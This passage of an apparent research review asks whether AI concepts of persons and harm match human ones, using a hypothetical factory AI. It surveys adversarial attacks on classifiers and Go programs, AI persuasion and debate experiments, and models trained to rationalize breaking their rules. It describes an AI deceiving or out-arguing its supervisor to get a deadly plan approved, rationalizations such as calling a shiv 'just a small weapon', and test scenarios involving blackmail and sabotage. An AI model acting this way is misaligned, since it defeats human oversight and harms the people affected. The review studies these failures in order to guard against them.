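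That conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over layers can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, a drop they could predict from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers, the trend with language-model size kept its sign, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

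In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of images. Shi and colleagues trace at least part of this to a change in what the test measures. The ten nearest items out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, but out of a million they are the closest 0.001%, and agreeing on those requires much finer distinctions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relational structure from distances. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds convergence in a network of links that joins all the items with the least total length. They calculate that about 88% of the links two models share just join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little evidence of global agreement.

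Models all learn from pictures and sentences that people made, but even complete agreement between them would not show that they agree with the supervisor, because the comparison does not include her. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a more relevant test. If brains share the same representation, the factors that make models more alike should also make them more like human brain activity. A positive result would still be evidence about representations as a whole, not about particular boundaries. A photograph of a man beside a press could have the same neighbours in the man's brain, the supervisor's brain and the AI, even if the three put the edge of the man in different places.

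### Persons, agents and harm

None of these studies tests whether people and AI systems agree on the boundaries of persons or agents, or whether language models apply "person", "agent" or "harm" to the same cases as people do. The evidence for the first condition is therefore indirect. It comes from objects such as sheep and cakes, and from similarities in the way models arrange images and text.

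In a direct test, researchers could give people and models the same awkward cases, such as a pacemaker, a prosthetic hand, a glove, a mouthful of food, and the air in someone's lungs. They could ask whether each thing is part of the person, and then whether damaging or removing it would cross the person's boundary. Agreement among people would set the standard, as it did in the odd-one-out study. But randomly selected cases would not be enough, because an AI looking for an excuse would not select its cases at random.

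### Images that people and networks classify differently

Computer vision researchers have long searched for images that networks and people classify differently. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In the standard test on small colour images, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the range, which people rarely notice. One ordinary network correctly classified 94.8% of unaltered images but 0% of images under this kind of attack.

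Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, distinguish agreement on most cases, which ordinary tests measure, from agreement on all cases, which can only be tested by actively searching for exceptions. They suspected that networks learn a slightly different concept from people partly because people see each object at many distances and degrees of blur. So they trained a classifier on versions of each image at four resolutions at once, with added noise and small shifts. They also combined predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because when an attack changes the final output to "car", those layers often still predict "dog".

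They reported about 72% accuracy under attack on a set with ten categories and 48% on a harder set with a hundred. The attacks also began to make sense to people. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an online post that relies heavily on this work, describes an attack that turns a cloud into a "mountain" by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white pixels as snow. An elephant becomes a "dinosaur" when the attack makes it green and adds spikes. If these examples were typical, an overseer could handle the remaining disagreements much more easily, because she could see why the classifier had changed its answer.

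But the classifiers were much less robust than they first appeared. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks, using known techniques, on versions trained with the released code. Accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on the ten-category set and from 48% to 14% on the other. The original tests had missed these attacks because the classifier's randomness and its way of combining outputs hid the direction in which an attacker should change an image. Zhang and colleagues could interpret some of the successful alterations but not others. Many small changes still moved images across the network's category boundary for reasons a person wouldn't recognize.

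Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to estimate the size of the mismatch. For a category such as "cat", they considered every possible image to which a network assigns that label with more than 90% confidence. An image of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. They collected samples by starting with random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident that it was a cat. They then measured how many independent directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

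(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples in one direction. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is (1 + 1)² / (1 + 1) = 2. Photographs in a category had a ratio of about 10, but the network's samples had a ratio of about 3,060. Most of the network's "cat" samples look like noise. A second measure gave about 20 dimensions for photographs and at least 500 for the network. These gaps are large because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With two choices in each dimension, 20 dimensions allow about a million combinations, while 3,060 allow a number with more than 900 digits.

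The problem extended beyond small classifiers to CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The images it matched strongly to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, as did the images it matched strongly to a string of gibberish. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had categories with fewer dimensions. Even the most robust network had a ratio of about 250, and its samples looked right to people in only a few categories, such as horses, dogs and deer.

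The comparison probably overstates the gap, because Salvatore and colleagues estimated the human category from photographs without asking people to classify anything. People also recognize cats in sketches and cartoons, so their category must be wider than a collection of cat photographs. That extra width doesn't explain why a network would label noise a cat. If the AI's concept of an unharmed worker were this loose, an enormous number of outcomes with nobody in the bay would satisfy a search for plans that leave "the worker unharmed."

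### A Go program that misjudged rings of stones

The factory AI may be far more capable than an image classifier, and one might expect greater capability to correct its concepts. Go provides a test of this because computers now play it much better than people do. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The rules therefore define exactly which stones belong to a group and when the opponent has surrounded it.

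Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. At a setting where KataGo plays much better than the best humans, the opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched about ten million positions for each move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the opponent captured the ring.

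Amateurs could beat the opponent, but it had found a kind of position in which KataGo misjudged whether a group was safe. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the opponent's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's internal activity differed between rings and nearly identical groups without a ring, mainly in a few channels of one layer. They did not identify the rule KataGo was following, but a simple hypothetical rule would fail in a similar way. For example, a program might count the empty points next to a group by stepping from stone to stone without recording where it has been. It would count correctly along a straight line of stones, but on a ring it would never reach an end and would count the same points again, so a group about to be captured would look safe. Such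 a program could pass many tests if few of them included rings.

More training on rings did not solve the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions with rings to its training. A new opponent still won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, even with a large amount of search.
- The researchers alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A fresh opponent won 81% of games against the result at a moderate search setting, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.
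- They replaced the network with one of a different design. It had the same weakness.

In most of the attacks that worked reliably, the rings differed in ways that hardly changed their difficulty for people. This is the most worrying part for an overseer, because the programs failed on cases where the human concept is still clear. The defended programs learned to handle the rings in their training without learning the general concept that amateurs use.

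### Whether convergence comes from the world or from training

Two explanations of why AI systems and people agree on ordinary cases have different implications for unusual ones. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, they agree mainly because the structure of the world should lead any capable learner to the same summaries. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* instead attributes the agreement to learners developing similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures.

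The post compares this to evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to move quickly through water, but the shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid and octopuses, which lack one, evolved differently. All learners have limited memory and computation, so they benefit from compressing what they observe, and treating a body as a single object compresses a great deal. The post therefore predicts that bodies in space will be among the most widely shared concepts, and that there will be less agreement on concepts that depend on a learner's senses, scale or exposure to human language. These concepts may match human ones in most cases but differ when a system optimizes hard for them. The main concern is an AI's concept of goodness, which people may come to rely on because it has agreed with theirs so far.

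Suppose the factory AI searches for a plan that leaves the worker unharmed by its own concept of a living person but kills him by the supervisor's. If "living person" is a natural abstraction and the AI has learned it, the search should find little except cases that people also find hard to judge, such as severe hypothermia, and making the AI more capable should not produce obvious errors. If the concept is only convergent, the search may find cases that anyone could judge easily, and a harder search should find more of them. New training or a new design might also change which cases the AI gets wrong. A safe record on ordinary shifts is good evidence about unusual plans if the AI has learned a natural abstraction, but much weaker evidence if the concept is only convergent.

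The results from images and Go fit the second prediction better. They don't refute the first, because the theorem in *Natural Latents* assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and KataGo predicted the fate of its rings wrongly. It may have failed to learn a natural abstraction that exists. Either way, the supervisor can't tell from everyday performance whether the AI has learned the concept or something that usually agrees with it. An AI that runs a plant may learn the concept of a body more reliably than KataGo learned the concept of a ring, because it sees people every day and has to predict what they do. But a plan that exploits a mismatch would probably involve a situation that rarely occurs in the plant.

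More evidence of convergence is unlikely to settle the dispute, because both views predict it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge "already overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations.

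Several people who replied to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* questioned its contrast between features of the world and concepts that many learners share. One thought the post had not made clear how the two could differ. This commenter thought that nearly all learners face the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and that learners with different senses should still agree on a great deal. The same commenter doubted that human goodness is a natural abstraction. Another commenter, whose position was closer to the post's, suggested that abstractions are natural only relative to an environment. Systems trained on chess might share many concepts, while those trained on a more open-ended game could end up with different ones depending on how they learned.

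One exchange was about whether similarity depends on an arbitrary choice of measurements. A commenter pointed out that colours close together in one colour system can be far apart in another, so natural groupings would require a natural set of measurements. Someone answered that information theory avoids this problem because a reversible change of measurements leaves the underlying pattern recoverable. The commenter replied that nobody had shown that information theory identifies the best concepts for prediction.

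One commenter suggested comparing learners by training one on labels produced by the other, then checking whether they generalize in the same way. In the supervisor's case, people could label thousands of ordinary factory events as crossings or not, train a network on those labels, and compare its classifications with their own on events outside the training set. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's distinction suggests adding a search by another system for events that the network classifies as harmless but people consider crossings. KataGo's developers had plenty of ordinary games to learn from, but only an opponent trained to beat their program found the rings.

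## Experiments on how wording and persuasion sway human judges

An AI might learn its supervisor's concept of a person exactly, without the odd exceptions that researchers found in image classifiers and Go programs. The supervisor would still have to apply that concept to a proposal worded by the AI, and then stand by her verdict while the AI argued with her. Psychologists have put people in both situations. Their participants already know what torture is, or already have an answer to a physics question, so the results show how much having a concept or belief protects someone from being swayed.

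### Milder words for the same act

In *Controlling the narrative* (2021), Walker, Turpin and colleagues tested how 1,906 US residents judged an action when a speaker replaced a disagreeable term with a more agreeable one for much the same thing, such as "torture" with "enhanced interrogation". The University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak* gives another of their pairs, working at a "slaughterhouse" or at a "meat-processing plant". Participants judged the actions more favourably when they read the more agreeable terms.

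Wording could have this effect in two ways. Readers told of "enhanced interrogation" may picture something milder, such as loud music and sleepless nights, than readers told of "torture" do. Or both may picture the same act, but the milder term makes it seem less bad. Walker and colleagues partly separated these explanations by describing some actions in more detail, which reduced the influence of the term but did not eliminate it. The details presumably corrected what readers had imagined. The remaining influence suggests that wording also changes how bad a known act seems, although even a detailed description leaves some gaps for readers to fill.

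Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019) describes five experiments that bear more directly on the second explanation. In the first, 293 people read an article whose title called the treatment of terrorism suspects either "torture" or "enhanced interrogation". In all five, both liberals and conservatives responded more negatively to "torture", even when the two terms came with identical descriptions.

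In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, participants read short stories in which someone broke a norm, and they rated the violation as significantly less severe when the critical word was a euphemism. Euphemisms also weakened a late electrical brain response, the P600, without eliminating it, but had no comparable effect on an earlier response, the N400. The researchers took this to mean that euphemisms mainly affect how people evaluate a violation, and have less effect on whether they detect it. The missing N400 effect is weak evidence, but if the researchers are right, the supervisor could recognize a boundary crossing and still object to it less than she should.

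She would also be unlikely to hold the wording against the AI. Walker and colleagues report that participants judged both the agreeable and the disagreeable descriptions to be largely truthful, and considered speakers who used them more trustworthy and moral than liars. An AI that writes "redistribute" can say that it told the truth, and many people would apparently agree, whereas it would lose its credibility if it wrote "Bay 4 is empty" and someone found the man there.

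Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, found that American partisans rated speakers who used their own side's slanted terms as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who described the same events neutrally. They thought badly of speakers who used the other side's terms. A plant manager worried about output might similarly think better of an AI that writes about "recovering throughput", though participants in these experiments did not judge an AI.

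Asking about specific acts seems to help. *Are Americans really okay with torture?* notes that several polls appeared to show majority support for the CIA's interrogation programme after a US Senate committee reported on it in December 2014. In Tufts Now's *No, Torture Is Not OK* (2014), the political scientist Richard Eichenberg pointed out that 70 to 80 percent of people reject the techniques in the report when pollsters describe them. These polls were taken at different times, so comparing them is weaker evidence than an experiment. The comparison still suggests an easy precaution for the factory: require every proposal to state what will touch each person in the bay and how hard.

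These experiments show that people who understand what happened can still judge it more leniently because of the word used to describe it. The euphemisms here still refer to the act, whereas "redistribute 70 kg of water and carbon compounds" leaves out the victim. The experiments did not test whether readers could infer a victim from such a description.

### Persuaders who can answer back

An AI in conversation can respond to a supervisor's objections, unlike a written proposal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured what this adds to persuasion in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

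In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a human or one of six commercial AI models, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders had incentives to do well, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers in the expert groups. The debaters also chose the policy positions and had weeks to prepare.

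The table shows how many points each group of humans shifted agreement on the 100-point scale, relative to the control group, and how many more points the AI models shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Background | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Representative UK sample | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
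| 19 professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models therefore moved people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each layperson and debater was, and none exceeded the AI average.

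To help the humans catch up, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and see what the AI would have written instead. Coaching improved their results by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

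Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked better. Before coaching, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The likely reason is that a faster persuader can make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied.

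A supervisor with ninety seconds to decide would struggle to deal with 37 claims about boilers, contracts and safety margins. The factory could limit the length and speed of the AI's replies and allow only as many claims as she can check. These limits would remove the AI's advantage over a coached debater, but a coached debater still moved people by nearly 10 points.

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion affects what people do as well as what they say. After a conversation with an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

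Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. This doesn't help a supervisor who has to decide about the press tonight, but it would make it harder for an AI to persuade a plant's management once and rely on their support indefinitely.

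### Arguing for answers that are false

Quiz questions show more clearly than policy questions whether persuasion has led someone into a mistake, because policy questions rarely have answers that everyone accepts as correct. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports experiments in which human or AI persuaders tried to steer quiz takers toward correct or incorrect answers. Quiz takers earned money for answering correctly, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answers they had been assigned to promote. The AI persuaders did better than the humans.

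Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, added a track record so that people could learn which assistants to distrust. Psychology students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

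Their third experiment is the closest to the supervisor's situation. In the first four conversations, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. The fifth covered the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model always argued against that answer. The table shows how often the model persuaded the student to abandon the correct answer.

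| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students received feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between the two figures in the bottom row could easily be chance, so without feedback the model's record had no reliable effect. With feedback, students learned to distrust a model that had misled them, but about one in five still gave up a correct answer. A simple formula that Jones and colleagues used in an earlier experiment to estimate how often people would switch by chance gives 2.5% for someone who is 95% confident. A bare message stating the wrong answer persuaded 17% of students overall, compared with 42% for conversations, so argument contributed a good deal.

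People were even easier to persuade when they were unsure. In an experiment without feedback, when students had little confidence about the final question, a model that had been wrong four times persuaded them 89% of the time, and one that had been right four times did so 90% of the time. Trust tended to start high and fall only when students learned that the model had been wrong.

In the first conversations of the two earlier experiments, which covered questions students felt confident about, the model changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. That gap disappeared on questions they were unsure about. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion better. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

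Students who noticed that the model was often wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, those whose model had been wrong in all four early conversations thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. The supervisor faces the same uncertainty when she tries to tell an evasive proposal from an honest error.

The factory supervisor would also find out whether the AI's warning was true only if she ignored it. If the AI claims that halting the press would burst a boiler and talks her out of halting it, the worker dies and nobody learns whether the boiler would have burst. She could check the AI's claims by sometimes halting operations on days when a halt would cause little disruption, or by testing the AI on questions that an engineer has already answered.

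### From policy questions to a visible injury

Nobody in these experiments was asked to deny something they could see. A student who was 95% sure of a physics answer was relying on memory and intuition, and wasn't allowed to look it up. A supervisor with a working camera can look again while the AI is talking. It would presumably be much harder to convince her that the bay was empty, or that a bleeding man was uninjured, than to change her view on immigration or taxes, but the experiments didn't measure how much harder.

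But the AI can admit that the press will hit and injure the man, and still rely on its claims about his contract and the boiler, which she can't check on her screen. These claims are like the quiz questions, where an answer exists but the person being persuaded has no immediate way to check it. If she also has to weigh the man's safety against other goals, the AI is arguing about something close to a policy question, and there is strong evidence that people can be persuaded on such questions.

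The shared boundary concept therefore helps most when the rule depends only on whether the boundary is crossed. Under a rule such as "No operation may crush, cut or pierce anyone in the bay", the AI can dispute little except what the camera shows. Each exception, however reasonable, lets the AI make a claim that the overseer can't check by looking.

The difference in stakes makes it harder to predict what a real supervisor would do. Participants lost at most a small payment by changing their minds, while she would be responsible for a death. That might make her more stubborn, or more willing to believe in the boiler. The participants also volunteered for conversations with strangers, whereas she may have worked with the AI for months and found it right nearly every time. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people were easiest to mislead when a good record was combined with feedback.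 An AI that behaves well for a year and then lies once would have that advantage.

### Protecting the judge with an opposing AI

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on whether debate between AIs can protect a judge. Early evidence that it can came from experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In this setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. When later researchers removed the hidden text, debate did not consistently help judges do better than answering the question directly.

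The judges in many of these studies had no stake in the answer and no strong opinion about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject people have opinions about, COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether 121 claims were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judges could question the models, which cited sources.

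Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The conference version of the study adds claims about climate change, and in it Rahman and colleagues report that debate outperformed a single adviser by 4–10% across the two subjects.

For the supervisor, the important cases are those where the judge starts out right and the AI is wrong. When judges with mainstream views started with the true answer, a lone adviser arguing for a false one changed their minds in about 60% of 76 sessions. In debates, which also include an adviser arguing for the false answer, such judges abandoned the true answer only about 13% of the time. Debate had no clear advantage of this kind for judges with sceptical views. A lone adviser had talked them out of true answers less often, so an opposing adviser had fewer such changes to prevent.

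Carro and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They ran several experiments with a total of 507 human judges, chosen so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its judges were still wrong about four times in ten after the debate.

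Combining the judges' votes worked better than relying on one person. When Carro and colleagues counted votes in small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate together added almost nothing. Judges who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, so confidence was a useful but not very reliable signal. The factory might therefore ask three supervisors to read the same debate and vote separately. It could not simply use weaker AI judges instead, because debate gave them no consistent benefit.

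All these results depend on an opponent that can tell what is wrong. A second AI with its own camera could report the man in bay 4, and one with access to the boiler's pressure gauge could challenge the story about the explosion. But a second AI that receives only the first AI's account of the bay may know no more than the supervisor does. A second AI may also be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, the weakness that prover-estimator debate is meant to address.

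The results also do not settle what would happen with a much more capable AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues, who compared four kinds of oversight in games and used Elo ratings, as in chess, to measure the skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system. For a given gap, debate succeeded more often than the other three, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

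### Manipulation as a boundary crossing

If manipulating the supervisor counted as a boundary crossing, a rule against crossings would protect her judgement as well as the worker's body, and the AI would break it by tricking her into approving the press. One can argue that manipulation does count, because a crossing bypasses the channels a person controls, and people control what they believe partly by rejecting claims that seem false. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so this control seems to have had little effect. A false claim that the supervisor fails to reject arguably enters her mind without her control, much as poison enters her body in a drink she chose to swallow.

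The formal definitions give this argument little support. Critch's measure of infiltration leaves out any influence that the state of a person's senses already accounts for. The AI's message reaches the supervisor through her eyes, which belong to her passive boundary. If her present state and the words she is reading are enough to predict what she will believe next, infiltration is zero, even if the words are false. Critch's account of consent has a similar gap, because a supervisor who approves the press after believing a false story about a boiler is following her own decision rule, just as his paramecia were.

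davidad's account, in the same discussion where he sorted the hard cases, leaves slightly more room. He starts from a simplified model in which the world can affect a person's interior only through the senses. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse than it otherwise would, compared with a model that divides the world in the same way but allows direct influence across the dividing line. This is why he treated damaging sounds differently from ordinary speech: the simplified model represents sounds only as information. Something designed to affect the senses far more strongly than anything people normally encounter might also count, but exploiting a person's existing habits would not.

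This distinction gives odd results when applied to the persuasion experiments. An AI that writes 294 words in under a second is outside the normal range of human conversation, so one could argue that it crosses a boundary. An AI that writes 50 words every minute and a half is well within that range, although it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. "Bay 4 is empty" is an ordinary sentence even when it is a lie that gets a man killed, so a test based on how unusual the influence is would miss the simplest deceptions.

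A commenter in the same discussion raised a similar problem about cells. Viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. The commenter could not see how to distinguish the two without referring to the cell's preferences. Likewise, an overseer can't distinguish a warning from a manipulation by the reader's boundary alone, and would also have to consider whether the message is true and whether it serves the reader's interests.

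Even with a better definition, the supervisor would have to notice the manipulation while it was happening. The experiments suggest she probably wouldn't, since people rarely detected false claims, did not treat euphemisms as dishonest, and could not tell a mistaken adviser from a deceptive one. A colleague who reads the conversation afterwards and has time to check the claims would have a better chance of noticing it.

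davidad acknowledged much of this when he called advertising and persuasion a weak point of the boundaries idea. He thought that even existing patterns of advertising were "already pretty bad", and that safety would require additional criteria for psychological harm, including harm from superhuman persuasion. One option he mentioned was a formal criterion for deception, but applying it would mean modelling a person's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he did not consider entirely accurate. He also described how a ban on communication might work. Isolated AI systems of about human ability would examine each action that a more capable system proposed, and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. Someone replied that such a ban was probably not on the table, because countries were already using these systems against one another in economic competition.

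## Experiments on models that argue a rule does not apply

Many AI systems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other programs can often read it. The factory supervisor could use it to see how the AI decided that a proposal was acceptable. Suppose the rule is "No operation may crush, cut or pierce anyone in the bay", and the AI reasons that the press closes slowly, so the worker will be compressed but not crushed. The AI has narrowed the meaning of "crush" to exclude the operation from the rule, without misquoting the rule or denying that a man is in the bay.

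This is motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner argues for a conclusion it was already inclined to reach. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) borrow the idea from psychology and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model can faithfully record reasoning that was biased from the start. So even if the supervisor knew the AI's written reasoning was faithful, she would still have to check whether it was sound.

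The wording of an argument is not enough to tell whether the reasoning is motivated. The supervisor also reads an exception into the rule when she lets the medic inject a collapsed worker. Her reasoning is motivated if she started from the conclusion and read the rule to fit it, which is hard to see from outside. Researchers can get around this by training a model toward some behaviour and then giving it a rule against that behaviour, so that they know which behaviour it favours before it starts to reason.

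Howe and Carroll trained one version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, to comply with harmful requests, and others to hold harmless preferences, such as taking money now over a larger sum later. They then gave each version written principles that called for the opposite. The longer the models were trained, the less they followed the principles and the more they rationalized. One model, whose principles favoured long-term benefit, chose the immediate payment and played down the larger one, writing "I may not even need it in a year". Another concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

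Models trained to be cautious rationalized in the same way when their principles called for taking risks, so the effect doesn't depend on the forbidden behaviour being harmful. The prompts probably encouraged the rationalizing, though, because in four of the five tasks Howe and Carroll asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the principles. When they simply told the models to follow the principles, compliance improved, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training.

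### A model rewarded for breaking its constitution

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model to follow a set of rules before rewarding it for breaking them. They used gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model that OpenAI released publicly. They taught it a constitution, a document describing how a model should behave, with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The original model rarely showed the last two preferences, so they were a good test of whether it had learned the constitution. After training, the models almost always picked the American company and the cheese common in America.

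The constitution also covers redescription. Under its harm rule, a harmful request stays harmful however someone phrases it, and its honesty rule forbids misleading people "through implication or omission".

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalized them for answering the same requests in plain words. For comparison, they trained the original model the same way.

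| | Trained on a constitution | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to recast requests, halfway through | 60% | 82% |
| Harmful answers to recast requests, at the end | 85–91% | 92% |
| Share of harmful answers at the end whose reasoning argued that the rules did not apply | 92% | 34% |

The constitution slowed the training but hardly changed its final result. The slowing didn't depend on the harm rule, because training slowed about as much for a model trained on a constitution without that rule.

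The models differed most in how they reasoned. The original model often treated a seriously harmful request as an ordinary optimization problem and gave no justification for answering. The models trained on a constitution called the request harmful or asked whether they should answer it before about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, compared with 24% for the original model. They then usually found a reason to go ahead, as when one called a shiv, an improvised knife, "just a small weapon".

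The 92% includes several kinds of excuse. Some models called the request hypothetical, and others decided that adding a warning made an answer acceptable. But narrowing the rule was common. Given a request for ways to use stolen credit card details without being caught, one model called this a "non-lethal crime", and another wrote that the request was "about crime, but not violence". Both reduced serious harm to physical harm, although the rule also covers exploitation and crimes that injure others. A third wrote that the user was "just asking for an analysis", treating advice on committing a crime as if it were only a study of one.

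Reminding the models of their rules only partly restored their refusals. Halfway through the training, Khursheed and colleagues tested two reminders separately: putting the constitution in the model's instructions, and starting its reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against the constitution. The first reduced harmful answers in all 12 training runs and the second in 11, but most of the effect of the training remained. In 524 of 3,458 comparisons with an opening that only restated the problem, the second reminder turned an answer into a refusal. The small effect isn't surprising, since these models were already bringing up their rules and arguing that they didn't apply.

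### Whether explaining a rule makes it harder to narrow

A rule should be harder to narrow when the reader knows its purpose. Anyone who understands that the ban on crushing exists to keep workers alive will see that "compressed but not crushed" misses the point. Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing a list of bare rules with a version that also explained the values behind them. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, the explanations reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify breaking them.

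*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers put the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining such opportunities reduced this only to 15%. Training on examples where the assistant also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%. The tests did not examine whether the model had reinterpreted a rule.

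Khursheed and colleagues found no such benefit once they rewarded models for breaking the rules. They had trained models on three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons for the rules, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. All three versions led to about the same rate of harmful answers and the same kinds of excuse.

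These results may be compatible. Li and colleagues tested models without afterwards rewarding them for breaking the rules, so explanations might prevent casual misreadings but fail when a model has a strong incentive to misread. The reason that Khursheed and colleagues supplied was also odd. Their third constitution tells the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. This reason explains why harm matters to America, but it gives a model little help in deciding what counts as harm, such as whether a shiv is covered. A reason based on what happens to the victim might work better, but none of their constitutions gave one. They also taught each constitution only once, which makes small differences between the three hard to interpret.

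### Reciting a rule while breaking it

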